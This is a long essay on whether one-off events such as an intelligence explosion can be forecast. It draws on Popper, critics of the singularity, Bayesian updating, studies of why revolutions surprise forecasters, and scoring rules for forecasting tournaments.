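This rests on Popper's distinction between a law and a trend, which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length. One of his example laws is that a thread of a certain kind breaks under any weight above one pound. If somebody hangs two pounds on such a thread, the law implies that it will break. A trend is only a record of what has happened so far, and it lasts as long as the conditions behind it do. Marx had pointed to a trend, the accumulation of means of production, but Popper doubted that it would continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought historicists mistook trends for laws because they couldn't imagine the conditions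 changing.

Popper would surely have called Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns a trend rather than a law. It describes the only technological history anyone has observed, and nobody can test a universal law on a single case. For the same reason, Popper said, even the most careful study of one caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. The trend towards cheaper and faster computing has depended on investment, electricity, engineers and physical room for smaller components. A forecaster who projects the curve to 2045 because it has always gone up makes the mistake Popper described. Forecasters avoid it if they name these conditions and estimate how long each will last.

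The same distinction separates a *conditional prediction*, which applies if certain conditions hold, from a *prophecy*, which is unconditional. In *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, a 1948 lecture, Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without any "if" only because the solar system is unusual. It repeats its motions, and vast empty spaces protect it from outside interference, so the conditions stay the same. Societies are open to interference and keep changing, so social scientists can't predict revolutions in the same way. Popper also pointed out elsewhere that a prediction can alter what it predicts, which he called the Oedipus effect. A forecast doesn't affect an eclipse, but a government that expects a revolution may arrest the leaders or give in to some of their demands. Similarly, a widely believed forecast of an intelligence explosion could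 attract the money that brings it about, or lead to laws that prevent it.

All this counts against forecasting revolutions with the precision and certainty of astronomy, but it doesn't rule out estimating the chance of one. How well people make such estimates has to be judged from their past forecasts.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

The second step of Popper's argument is the weak one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that he got his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this doesn't show that there is any such knowledge or that it will matter. The article compares him to a professor who tells students they will fail some questions because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. Its writer is willing to bet that unexpected discoveries will affect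 history, and objects only that Popper used logic to show this when he needed evidence.

The article mentions but doesn't pursue another objection that seems more useful. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. The Human Genome Project is a clearer case, because in 1990 its planners expected to have the human DNA sequence within about fifteen years. They couldn't have written out the sequence in advance, but they could say what kind of thing they would learn and roughly when. They announced the project's completion in 2003.

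So the second step could mean that people can't state the content of a discovery before anyone has made it, which is nearly a truism. It could also mean that they can never predict that someone will make a discovery of a certain kind, which is false. The conclusion about history requires the false version, because a discovery often changes history through what it lets people do, and people can sometimes foresee that without knowing how the discovery will work. Popper said he had a stricter proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. That would not rule out the genome planners' prediction, because they predicted that they would have results, not what the results would be.

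A forecaster can therefore predict an intelligence explosion, in which machines come to design better machines, without being able to design such a machine. Such a prediction is more reliable when less remains to be worked out. The genome planners already had methods that worked, and mainly needed to make them faster and cheaper. Physicists understood the basic reaction in a fusion power station before anyone tried to build one, yet engineering problems have proved many confident forecasts of the date wrong. With an intelligence explosion, nobody can be sure that people have identified all the problems. So Popper's argument is a good reason to keep forecasts of an intelligence explosion vague and uncertain, but it doesn't prove them impossible.

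Even Vinge's version of the singularity, in which forecasting fails, fits this pattern. To predict that failure, he only had to predict that greater-than-human minds would exist, not what they would think.

### The charges of historicism and faith

In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox applies Popper's critique to the Singularity, which he says many writers treat as the natural result of broad patterns in human knowledge or in history itself. He places speculation about its likelihood on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and what Popper attacked as prophecy. In Popper's illustration, the statement that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, and the statement that a shelter must be built a certain way to survive one is a technological prediction. Silcox puts the Singularity in between because people regard it both as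 a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason.

The best reply is that a forecaster can often separate the two parts. "If a system can do all the work of an AI laboratory, then running more copies of it will speed up the laboratory's progress" is a technological prediction that engineers could test. "Nobody will understand the world afterwards" is a claim about the limits of human reason, and it doesn't help estimate whether the machines will arrive. But Silcox's description still fits anyone who presents the whole sequence as destiny.

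In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, the machine-learning engineer Christian Perone (2017) objects to the scientific status that people claim for the predictions of Kurzweil and others, not to the predictions themselves, some of which he admires. Historicists believed they had discovered the laws of history and could therefore foretell its course, and Perone thinks futurists now do the same with their exponential laws. He considers such predictions personal opinions, not scientific "by any means", and thinks they become dangerous when people use them to argue for control over others.

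Perone is right about exponential curves treated as laws of history, but his conclusion is too broad. It covers every forecast about the subject, while Popper's standard applies to particular statements. For example, the forecast "The price of a given amount of computing will halve at least five times in the next ten years" comes from the same futurist tradition, and anybody can check it. A forecast can also be a personal opinion and still have a probability, since Ramsey and de Finetti treated probabilities as personal opinions.

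A third charge is that people who believe in the Singularity do so on faith. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) consider propositions that are "weighty-and-unseen", meaning that they imply something momentous that nobody has yet observed. Their example is that the Singularity will come within about a century. They recognise three possible grounds for believing such a proposition: a rationalist needs a proof or at least a very good argument, an empiricist needs to have perceived the event directly, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. They reject the abstract arguments for the Singularity and add that observable facts count against it, since a bright toddler at the time was far better at conversation than any machine. They conclude that belief in the Singularity is a kind of religious faith, and not a high-ranking one. They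 later clarified that they were judging the believers, and that the Singularity might still come.

The charge that a claim is held on faith differs from the charge that it is unfalsifiable. Someone can have complete faith that a particular lottery ticket will win on Saturday, and the claim may well be refuted by Sunday. Someone might also have excellent reasons for an open-ended claim that no observation could refute.

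The problem with the argument is its list of grounds. Astronomers infer from physics and from other stars that the Sun will run out of fuel. Nobody has perceived this or deduced it from axioms, but astronomers don't take it on faith. If Bringsjord and Bringsjord count this inference as a good enough argument, the dispute becomes whether the arguments for an intelligence explosion are good enough too. Vinge made a similar reply to a longer version of their paper. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics, and since nobody can run a decisive experiment on future progress, he suggested considering several scenarios and watching for symptoms and benchmarks. One of those benchmarks has changed since then. The best language models now converse better than any toddler, so a fact that Bringsjord and Bringsjord counted against the Singularity no longer holds. This doesn't prove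 that a singularity is coming, but articles of faith don't usually gain or lose support in this way.

### Past events leave traces

Scientists study many events that happened only once, and for a time Popper seemed to put some of this work outside science. *The Poverty of Historicism* described the evolution of life on Earth as a unique process, so an account of it was a historical statement, not a law. In his 1974 autobiography, he called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory. He was partly worried that "the fittest survive" is true by definition if the fittest are the ones that survive.

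He took this back in *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 1977. He now thought biologists could state the theory of natural selection in a form that was not a tautology. In its strictest form, in which every feature of an organism evolved because it was useful, the theory was testable, and apparently false, because there were exceptions.

In 1980 Popper wrote to *New Scientist* to correct people who believed he had denied scientific status to palaeontology and other historical sciences. He said their hypotheses were often testable, because a hypothesis about a unique event may imply predictions or *retrodictions*, which are checkable statements about the past. So a claim isn't outside science merely because it concerns an event that happens only once, and anyone who cites Popper against the singularity on that ground alone has misread him.

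The philosopher Carol Cleland's *Historical Science, Experimental Science, and the Scientific Method* (2001) explains more fully how these tests work. Historical scientists usually start with several rival explanations and, instead of repeating the event, look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which scientists had variously blamed on disease, volcanoes, a changing climate, an exploding star and a meteorite. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported that clay from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than usual. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. A nearby exploding star might also have supplied it, but should have left a form of plutonium that the team couldn't find. Other researchers later found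 mineral grains that only an enormous shock could have produced.

Cleland attributes this method's success to an asymmetry in time. A stone that breaks a window scatters hundreds of pieces of glass, and a detective needs only a few of them to work out what happened. A burglar who wanted to hide the event completely would have to remove every piece. Present conditions leave the future much less settled than the past. Before the stone reaches the window, a gust of wind or an animal in its path might be enough to save the glass.

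If an intelligence explosion is going to begin in 2045, it has causes today but no effects, so researchers can look only for causes and early stages. A volcanologist is in this position when the ground starts to tremble. Moving magma causes the tremors, but it sometimes stops before it reaches the surface, so tremors don't establish that the volcano will erupt. A layer of ash, by contrast, shows whether it did. Measurements of how much AI systems now contribute to AI research are like the tremors. They can make an explosion more or less likely, but they can't confirm or refute it as iridium and shocked minerals could for the meteorite.

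### Evidence that falls short of refutation

In practice people adjust their beliefs to evidence of the weaker kind all the time, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for doing it with credences. Evidence supports a hypothesis if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let H be "an intelligence explosion begins by 2045", and suppose someone's credence in H is 0.3. Let E be "before 2035, AI systems do most AI research for three years in a row and progress gets no faster". The person gives E a probability of 0.1 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false, so their overall probability for E is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24. If E occurs, their credence in H should fall to (0.3 × 0.1) / 0.24 = 0.125.

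No observation has contradicted "an explosion will begin by 2045", but this person now thinks it is less than half as likely as before. Refutation in Popper's sense is the extreme case, in which the evidence has a probability of 0 if H is true, so credence in H falls to 0.

The same calculation shows why no one can coherently treat every result as confirmation. If 2035 arrives and E has not occurred, the credence rises to 0.27 / 0.76, or about 0.355. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.24 × 0.125 + 0.76 × 0.355 = 0.3, which is the starting credence. The average equals the starting credence whatever numbers the person chooses, so if one result would raise the credence, the other must lower it. A believer who counts fast progress as evidence that an explosion is near, but slow progress as no evidence either way, is incoherent in the Dutch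 book sense.

The weak point is that no data determine the two probabilities for E. Another person might expect a three-year delay whether or not an explosion was coming, and give E a probability of 0.3 in both cases. Seeing E would then not change their mind, and the theorem can't show that they are wrong. Writing down probabilities for the evidence before seeing it does help. People can then find out that they disagree about what E would mean, and they can't decide afterwards that they had expected it all along.

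Popper rejected judging theories by their probability, arguing that scientists want theories that rule out a great deal and that such theories are less probable than cautious ones. This is a fair point about physics, where a bold law that survives severe tests is more useful than a safe platitude. It applies less well to the forecast of a single event, because someone deciding whether to prepare for an intelligence explosion wants to know how likely one is.

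Bayes' theorem applies even to "a singularity will occur some day", which no observation can refute. Suppose someone's credence in this claim is 0.5, and they think that if a singularity ever comes, there is a 60% chance that it will begin by 2100. If 2100 passes without one, their credence should fall to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.29. Now suppose a second person also starts at 0.5 but spreads the possible dates evenly over the next million years. The same decades without a singularity would lower their credence only to about 0.49998, so nothing that happens in their lifetime could count for much against the claim. Both people give the claim the same probability, but asking how much of that probability falls before 2100 would show how their views differ.

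## The record of forecasting revolutions

People have often been badly wrong about when a revolution would come, although those who argue that one-time events can be forecast often give revolutions as an example. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) collected evidence on three revolutions, including the Russian and the Iranian. Early in 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that people of his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia, and the Tsar fell less than two months later. A CIA study of September 1977 found Iran to be an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the Iranian Revolution from abroad, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following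 April.

All these people had good information and strong reasons to get the answer right. But Kuran chose revolutions that came as a surprise, so his cases can't show how often forecasters fail. A fair record would also include revolutions that people expected but that came late or never. In 1969 the dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of an essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He thought a war with China would help destroy it. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and that war never happened.

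### Hidden preferences

Kuran's explanation is that people who hate their government often pretend to support it, which he calls *preference falsification*. One person's protest will hardly change the government, but it may cost that person a job or their freedom. So each person weighs how others will treat them against the discomfort of lying. Let x be someone's private view, from 0 for full support of the government to 1 for full support of the opposition. Let S be the share of society that they expect to side openly with the opposition. They will side with it too if

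F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of that camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. In a simplified case where F(S) = S, f(1 − S) = 1 − S and N(x) = x, the condition becomes S > 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.7 publicly sides with the opposition only if they expect more than 30% of society to do so.

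That 30% is the person's *threshold*. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 rioters. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

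Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the same idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. His example is a society of ten people, whose thresholds are percentages of the population:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold later | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

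At first only person 1 protests. That is 10% of the society, which isn't enough to bring in anyone else. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and their threshold falls from 20 to 10. Person 2 joins person 1, which makes 20% and brings in person 3. That makes 30% and brings in person 4, and so on until everyone except person 10 is protesting.

The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46, so a survey of average discontent would hardly have detected the change. Such a survey could even wrongly suggest that one society is more likely to revolt than another. Suppose another society has one person with a threshold of 0, seven with 20, one with 60 and one with 100. Its average is 30, so its people are on average readier to protest than those in the table, but only person 1 protests.

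If an analyst accepts Kuran's model, knows nine of the ten thresholds exactly, and thinks person 2's is equally likely to be 10 or 20, they should give a mass protest a probability of 50%. Real analysts know much less, because the fear that keeps people from protesting also keeps them from answering questions honestly. The government of communist Czechoslovakia ran opinion polls, but every issue of its bulletin on them carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends and acquaintances. People may not even know their own threshold until the crowd is outside. So somebody can understand how revolutions spread and still be unable to say when the next one will start, though the model still allows them to give it a probability.

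The weakness of Kuran's model is that it can explain any outcome afterwards. It attributes a protest's spread to thresholds that were close together and a protest's failure to a gap between them. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp made a related complaint about Susanne Lohmann's formal model of the East German protests. He thought its assumptions were unrealistic and preferred surveys from 1990 that asked about the protesters' attitudes. Nobody measured thresholds in Leipzig in the summer of 1989. Unless somebody measures them before a protest, Kuran's model plausibly explains why revolutions surprise people but can't forecast them.

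### East Germany and hindsight

The demonstrations in Leipzig grew from about a thousand people in early September 1989 to several hundred thousand by the end of October. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9. In a survey for Kuran in February and March 1990, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes. Another 18% said yes, but not so quickly, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

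The word "peaceful" may have raised the last figure, since somebody who had expected a bloody revolution could truthfully say that a peaceful one surprised them. Asking people what they used to think is also unreliable. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports polls that asked West Germans about the future instead. In 1983, 7% said that Germany would absolutely or probably reunite in the foreseeable future. In 1989, 23% said so, and another 44% were unsure. Germany reunited in October 1990. So people had noticed the changes in Poland and the Soviet Union and adjusted in the right direction, but most still didn't expect reunification.

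The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how it ended. He gave each of four other groups a different outcome, presented as historical fact. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the account.

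| Outcome | Average probability from people told no outcome | Average probability from people told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All the groups had read the same account, yet people judged an outcome much more likely if they thought it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they couldn't keep it from influencing their answers.

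Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) found the same thing when people remembered their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. About three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened.

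These results suggest that hindsight led East Germans to exaggerate how much they had foreseen, so the true share who expected the revolution may have been even lower than the 5% in the Allensbach poll. The results also cast doubt on historians' claims that a revolution was inevitable. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote of the French Revolution that "though it took the world by surprise, it was the inevitable outcome" of a long process. Kuran thinks a revolution makes such accounts easy to write. Once it is safe to complain, grievances people had hidden for years come into the open, and a historian can use them to support almost any theory.

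Whether or not a singularity occurs by the end of the twenty-first century, someone will certainly argue afterwards that the outcome was obvious. That argument will be worth little unless its author wrote down a probability beforehand.

### An argument about prediction

In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on whether events like those of 1989 can be predicted. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that revolutions would keep surprising social scientists, because private preferences will remain hard to observe and small changes in them can have very large effects. That prediction has held up so far, though a forecaster who repeatedly named the month of a revolution in advance would refute it. In December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian vegetable seller, set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police,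 and within weeks protests were threatening Arab dictators who had ruled for decades. Kuran's model of revolution includes a similar case, in which one person's unpleasant visit to a ministry sets off an uprising. In a 2011 Project Syndicate article, *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, he pointed out that such uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from saying what they want.

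The sociologist Randall Collins defended prediction by citing his own forecast that Soviet power would shrink, which he had made in lectures in 1980 and in a 1986 book chapter, "The Future Decline of the Russian Empire". His theory, based on the rise and fall of states over many centuries, was that states tend to expand when they have more people and wealth than their enemies, or when they have enemies on only one side. The Soviet Union had richer enemies in several directions, and it was paying to control distant peoples who did not want to belong to it. Collins expected the cost to weaken the state and divide its rulers, after which the empire could break up along ethnic lines. He insisted that a real prediction needs both a theory about what follows from certain conditions and evidence that those conditions exist. This is close to the conditional prediction that Popper accepted and distinguished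 from prophecy.

Collins's forecast of the Soviet collapse was a good one, made when many people thought Soviet power was growing. But he gave a timescale of decades and no deadline, so nobody could have called him wrong if the Soviet Union had still existed in 2000. People also remember his forecast because it came true. To judge the theory, we would need to know how many other empires it implied at the time would collapse, and what happened to them.

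Charles Tilly, a sociologist and historian, doubted that revolutions were similar enough to follow one law. In *European Revolutions* (1993) he had compared them to traffic jams rather than eclipses (Popper's example of something astronomers can predict). Traffic jams have many different causes, vary in size, and have no clear boundary with ordinary heavy traffic. In the symposium Tilly argued that social scientists should stop looking for one model of all revolutions and study the smaller causal processes that combine differently in each. On this view, a rule based on past revolutions may fail when the mix of causes changes.

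Kuran and Collins disagree less than they seem to. Collins tried to identify a state that would weaken over decades, while Kuran denied that anyone could predict the month in which its subjects would discover how many of them wanted it gone. The French sociologist François Chazel also sees some merit in the arguments for unpredictability, mainly because it is so uncertain whether people will mobilise. He credits Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, with opening the debate and helping to spread the idea that drastic events needn't have equally large causes. If that is right, even a perfect list of a country's large problems would not be enough to predict the date of a revolution.

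### Ranking countries by risk

Statisticians have had more success identifying which countries are in most danger. The CIA, which had misjudged Iran, later paid for a research group called the Political Instability Task Force. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues in the group published their main model in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They used data for 1955 to 2003 on all countries with more than half a million people, and counted 141 outbreaks of instability in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). An outbreak could be a civil war, a genocide or similar mass killing by the state, or an "adverse regime change", such as the collapse of a democracy or the radical takeover in Iran.

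Goldstone and colleagues wanted to forecast harmful events, so their definition left out peaceful transitions to democracy, including several of those in Eastern Europe. The model was therefore not built to predict some of the revolutions best known for being surprising, which matters when comparing their work with Kuran's.

To find out what distinguished the countries in danger, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine, where doctors compare patients who had a heart attack with similar people who didn't. They matched each of the 117 outbreaks for which they had usable data with three stable countries from the same region, and compared all four countries using data from two years before the outbreak. If instability began in an African country in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They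 repeated this with three different random sets of stable countries.

The final model has only four variables: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Each variable multiplies the odds of an outbreak. The type of regime matters most, and the most dangerous type is a partial democracy in which rival factions fight for complete control. Its odds of an outbreak are more than thirty times those of a full autocracy.

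Goldstone and colleagues then chose a cut-off score so that the model made the same percentage of errors on both kinds of country. It classified more than 80% of them correctly. This figure comes from the data they used to build the model, so they also tested the model on later years. They ranked countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data. Most outbreaks in those years were in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth.

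An accuracy of 80% sounds as though four alarms out of five would be right, but outbreaks are too rare for that. Suppose that 2% of country-years see an outbreak and that the model is right 80% of the time for both kinds of country. In 10,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | Outbreak follows | No outbreak follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| No alarm | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |
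| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 2,120 alarms, or about 7.5%, are followed by an outbreak. The true base rate is 141 in about 7,500, or 1.9%, which lowers the share of correct alarms to about 7.1%. That share would be somewhat higher without countries already in conflict, where no new outbreak can start. If those made up a quarter of all country-years, for example, the base rate would be 2.5% and about 9% of alarms would be right. The share could also be lower, because the stable countries in the study had stayed stable for years before and after, and borderline countries would probably be harder to classify.

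A country with an alarm from the model is about fifteen times as likely to have an outbreak as one without (7.5% against 0.5%), which is useful to an aid agency with a limited budget. Always predicting "no outbreak" would be right more often than the model (98% of the time against 80%), but it wouldn't show which countries are at greater risk. The model gives little information about timing. A country whose risk stays at 7.5% a year has a 54% chance of at least one outbreak within ten years, but the odds against an outbreak in any particular year are more than twelve to one.

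Even the ranking may not last. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the same model over a longer period and found that its performance varied widely. It performed best in 1995–2004, the years on which Goldstone and colleagues had tested it, and relatively poorly after that. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of armed conflict and of non-violent uprisings, including one that Chenoweth had helped to build. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

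Tilly would have expected this, and it also fits Popper's warning about mistaking a trend for a law. Goldstone and colleagues took the standard precaution of testing their model on years not used to build it, and by ordinary standards it passed. But the test covered one decade, so it showed only that the model worked under that decade's conditions. Nobody could have known from the test that those years were unusually favourable.

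### A forecast for the 2010s

In 2010 Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, published a short forecast in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably see "growing instability" over the next decade. Ten years later, he and Andrey Korotayev, who has also analyzed Kurzweil's milestones, checked the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020) and concluded that it had been accurate.

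They compare revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds up slowly, and a researcher can measure it, but the trigger that releases it may be impossible to predict. The theory behind the forecast goes back to Goldstone's earlier work on revolutions, and it measures the pressure by multiplying three quantities:

Pressure = [(1/w) × U × A] × [(1/ε) × (e/s)] × [D × (1 − T)]

The first bracket measures popular hardship, where w is the typical wage relative to output per person, U is the share of people living in cities, and A is the share aged 20 to 29. The second measures competition among the elite, where ε is the average elite income relative to output per person, e is the size of the elite relative to the population, and s is the number of government jobs relative to the population. The third measures the weakness of the state, where D is national debt relative to output and T is the share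 of people who trust the government. Because the brackets are multiplied together, a 26% increase in each doubles the total.

Turchin and Korotayev used counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. The number per year rose about tenfold after 2010 in both the United States and Britain, and it also rose in France, Italy and Spain. In Turchin's favour, his forecast went against the trend. These kinds of unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years in the countries studied, and well-known writers were explaining why violence had declined.

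But the forecast had no resolution criterion. It didn't specify what would count as instability, and Turchin and Korotayev chose the measures after most of the decade had passed. They had a reason for their choice of measures, since revolutions and major government crises are too rare in these countries to show a trend. However, their definition of a demonstration includes any peaceful protest against the government by at least 100 people, and in the United States after 2010 such protests were five times as common as riots. Someone who took "instability" to mean political violence might give the forecast a lower score.

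The evidence for the increase also has problems. The counts come from a single database, and Turchin and Korotayev checked it against another only for the years up to 2010, which confirmed the earlier decline but not the later rise. The five countries aren't five independent successes, because they had all just been through the same financial crisis and protests in one country can encourage protests in another. Only the United States and Britain had fully developed models, and the British one appeared in 2017.

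The forecast was also not very risky, as unrest could only rise, fall or stay much the same, so its success is weak evidence for the theory. Suppose a reader in 2010 gave the theory a 50% chance of having forecasting power, and thought a rise was 80% likely if it did and 50% likely if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the rise should increase the reader's credence in the theory to about 62%. If the reader thought a rise was 70% likely even if the theory had no forecasting power, because unrest was already so low, the credence should increase only to about 53%.

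The events of 2020 illustrate the distinction between pressure and trigger. Turchin and Korotayev had finished their analysis in January. In May a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. Turchin and Korotayev added a postscript saying that their theory had not predicted the killing or the pandemic, but that other triggers would follow as long as the pressures remained. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute in any single year, because a quiet year can always be explained by the lack of a trigger so far. A deadline and a fixed measure of unrest would solve that problem.

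### How far the comparison with a singularity goes

The record shows that a one-time event can have a probability and be the subject of a testable forecast. There was only one Iranian Revolution, but Goldstone and colleagues could treat it as one of 141 outbreaks, and anyone can check their model's warnings against what happened.

The record of forecasting revolutions does much less to show where the probability of a singularity would come from. Each revolution is unique, but there are many similar cases to compare it with, and the 80% accuracy on countries heading for an outbreak came from examining 117 of them. There is no agreed earlier instance of a singularity in any of its versions. (Some economists compare it with the Industrial Revolution, but whether the two are similar enough is part of the dispute.) If somebody proposed a warning sign of an intelligence explosion, such as a sudden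 jump in the share of research that machines do, they could find out how often the sign appears and no explosion follows (the "no outbreak follows" column in the table of alarms), but not what share of explosions it would catch, because there have been none to check.

A shortage of cases would matter less if the causes were stable and well understood. Revolutions are much more familiar than a singularity, yet a model of them was doing worse within about a decade of its best years. When Foran (1997) used past social revolutions in the Third World to ask where new ones might occur, he similarly had to consider whether globalisation and the end of the Cold War had made revolutions harder. A singularity would by definition change the conditions under which people collected the earlier data, so forecasters have even less reason to expect old relationships to hold.

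The difference between ranking and timing weakens the analogy even more. Forecasters of revolutions have done best when comparing many countries in the same year and picking out the riskiest, which is possible because there are more than 150 countries. If an intelligence explosion would transform the whole world, forecasters have only one case and nothing to rank it against. They can compare laboratories or countries as places where it might begin, but most people ask whether it will happen by 2050 or 2100. That is a question about timing, which is where forecasters of revolutions have done worst.

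Like a revolution in Kuran's model, an intelligence explosion would be a chain in which each step makes the next possible, so a small difference at one step might decide whether the process continues or stops. The decisive facts in a revolution are private opinions, which frightened people conceal, but many of those in an intelligence explosion would be about how well machines perform, which engineers can measure. Even if companies kept these measurements secret, as the Czechoslovak government did with its polls, some people would have them.

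The surprise revolutions of 1917, 1979 and 1989 show that experts can be far too confident that nothing will happen. Some people also cite them as a reason to expect a singularity that most experts don't foresee. But a forecaster who predicted "no outbreak" for every country in every year since 1955 would have been right about 98% of the time, despite missing Iran.

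## Forecasting tournaments and the scoring of one-off events

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that can each happen only once, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The events can be unrelated. One tournament question in 2011 asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the new year, and others concerned nuclear tests and China's growth rate. Organisers can leave aside the dispute over whether a unique event has a probability, because they test each forecaster's probabilities as a set.

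### How the scores work

Let f be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (f − x)². It runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower scores are better on both rules. A forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a logarithmic score of 0.11 if the event happens, and 0.81 and 2.30 if it doesn't. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

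Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If someone believes the probability is p but reports f,

expected score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reported probability f affects the expected penalty only through (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p, the probability the forecaster believes. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

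Here are two invented forecasters, Mira and Tom, on five invented questions:

| Event | Happened? | Mira | Tom | Mira's Brier | Tom's Brier | Mira's log | Tom's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prime minister resigns by June | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| A ceasefire lasts all year | No | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| A central bank raises rates in March | Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
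| A volcano erupts by December | Yes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.640 | 0.903 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| Two airlines merge | No | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | | 0.188 | 0.185 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Tom wins narrowly on the Brier score, and Mira wins on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Without the volcano, Tom would have been far ahead on both. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, but scores on five questions don't establish who is the better forecaster.

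Good calibration isn't enough for a good score. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 60% for forty of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other sixty, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.15, because the forecasts separate the more likely events from the less likely ones. Forecasters call this ability *resolution* (unrelated to a resolution criterion).

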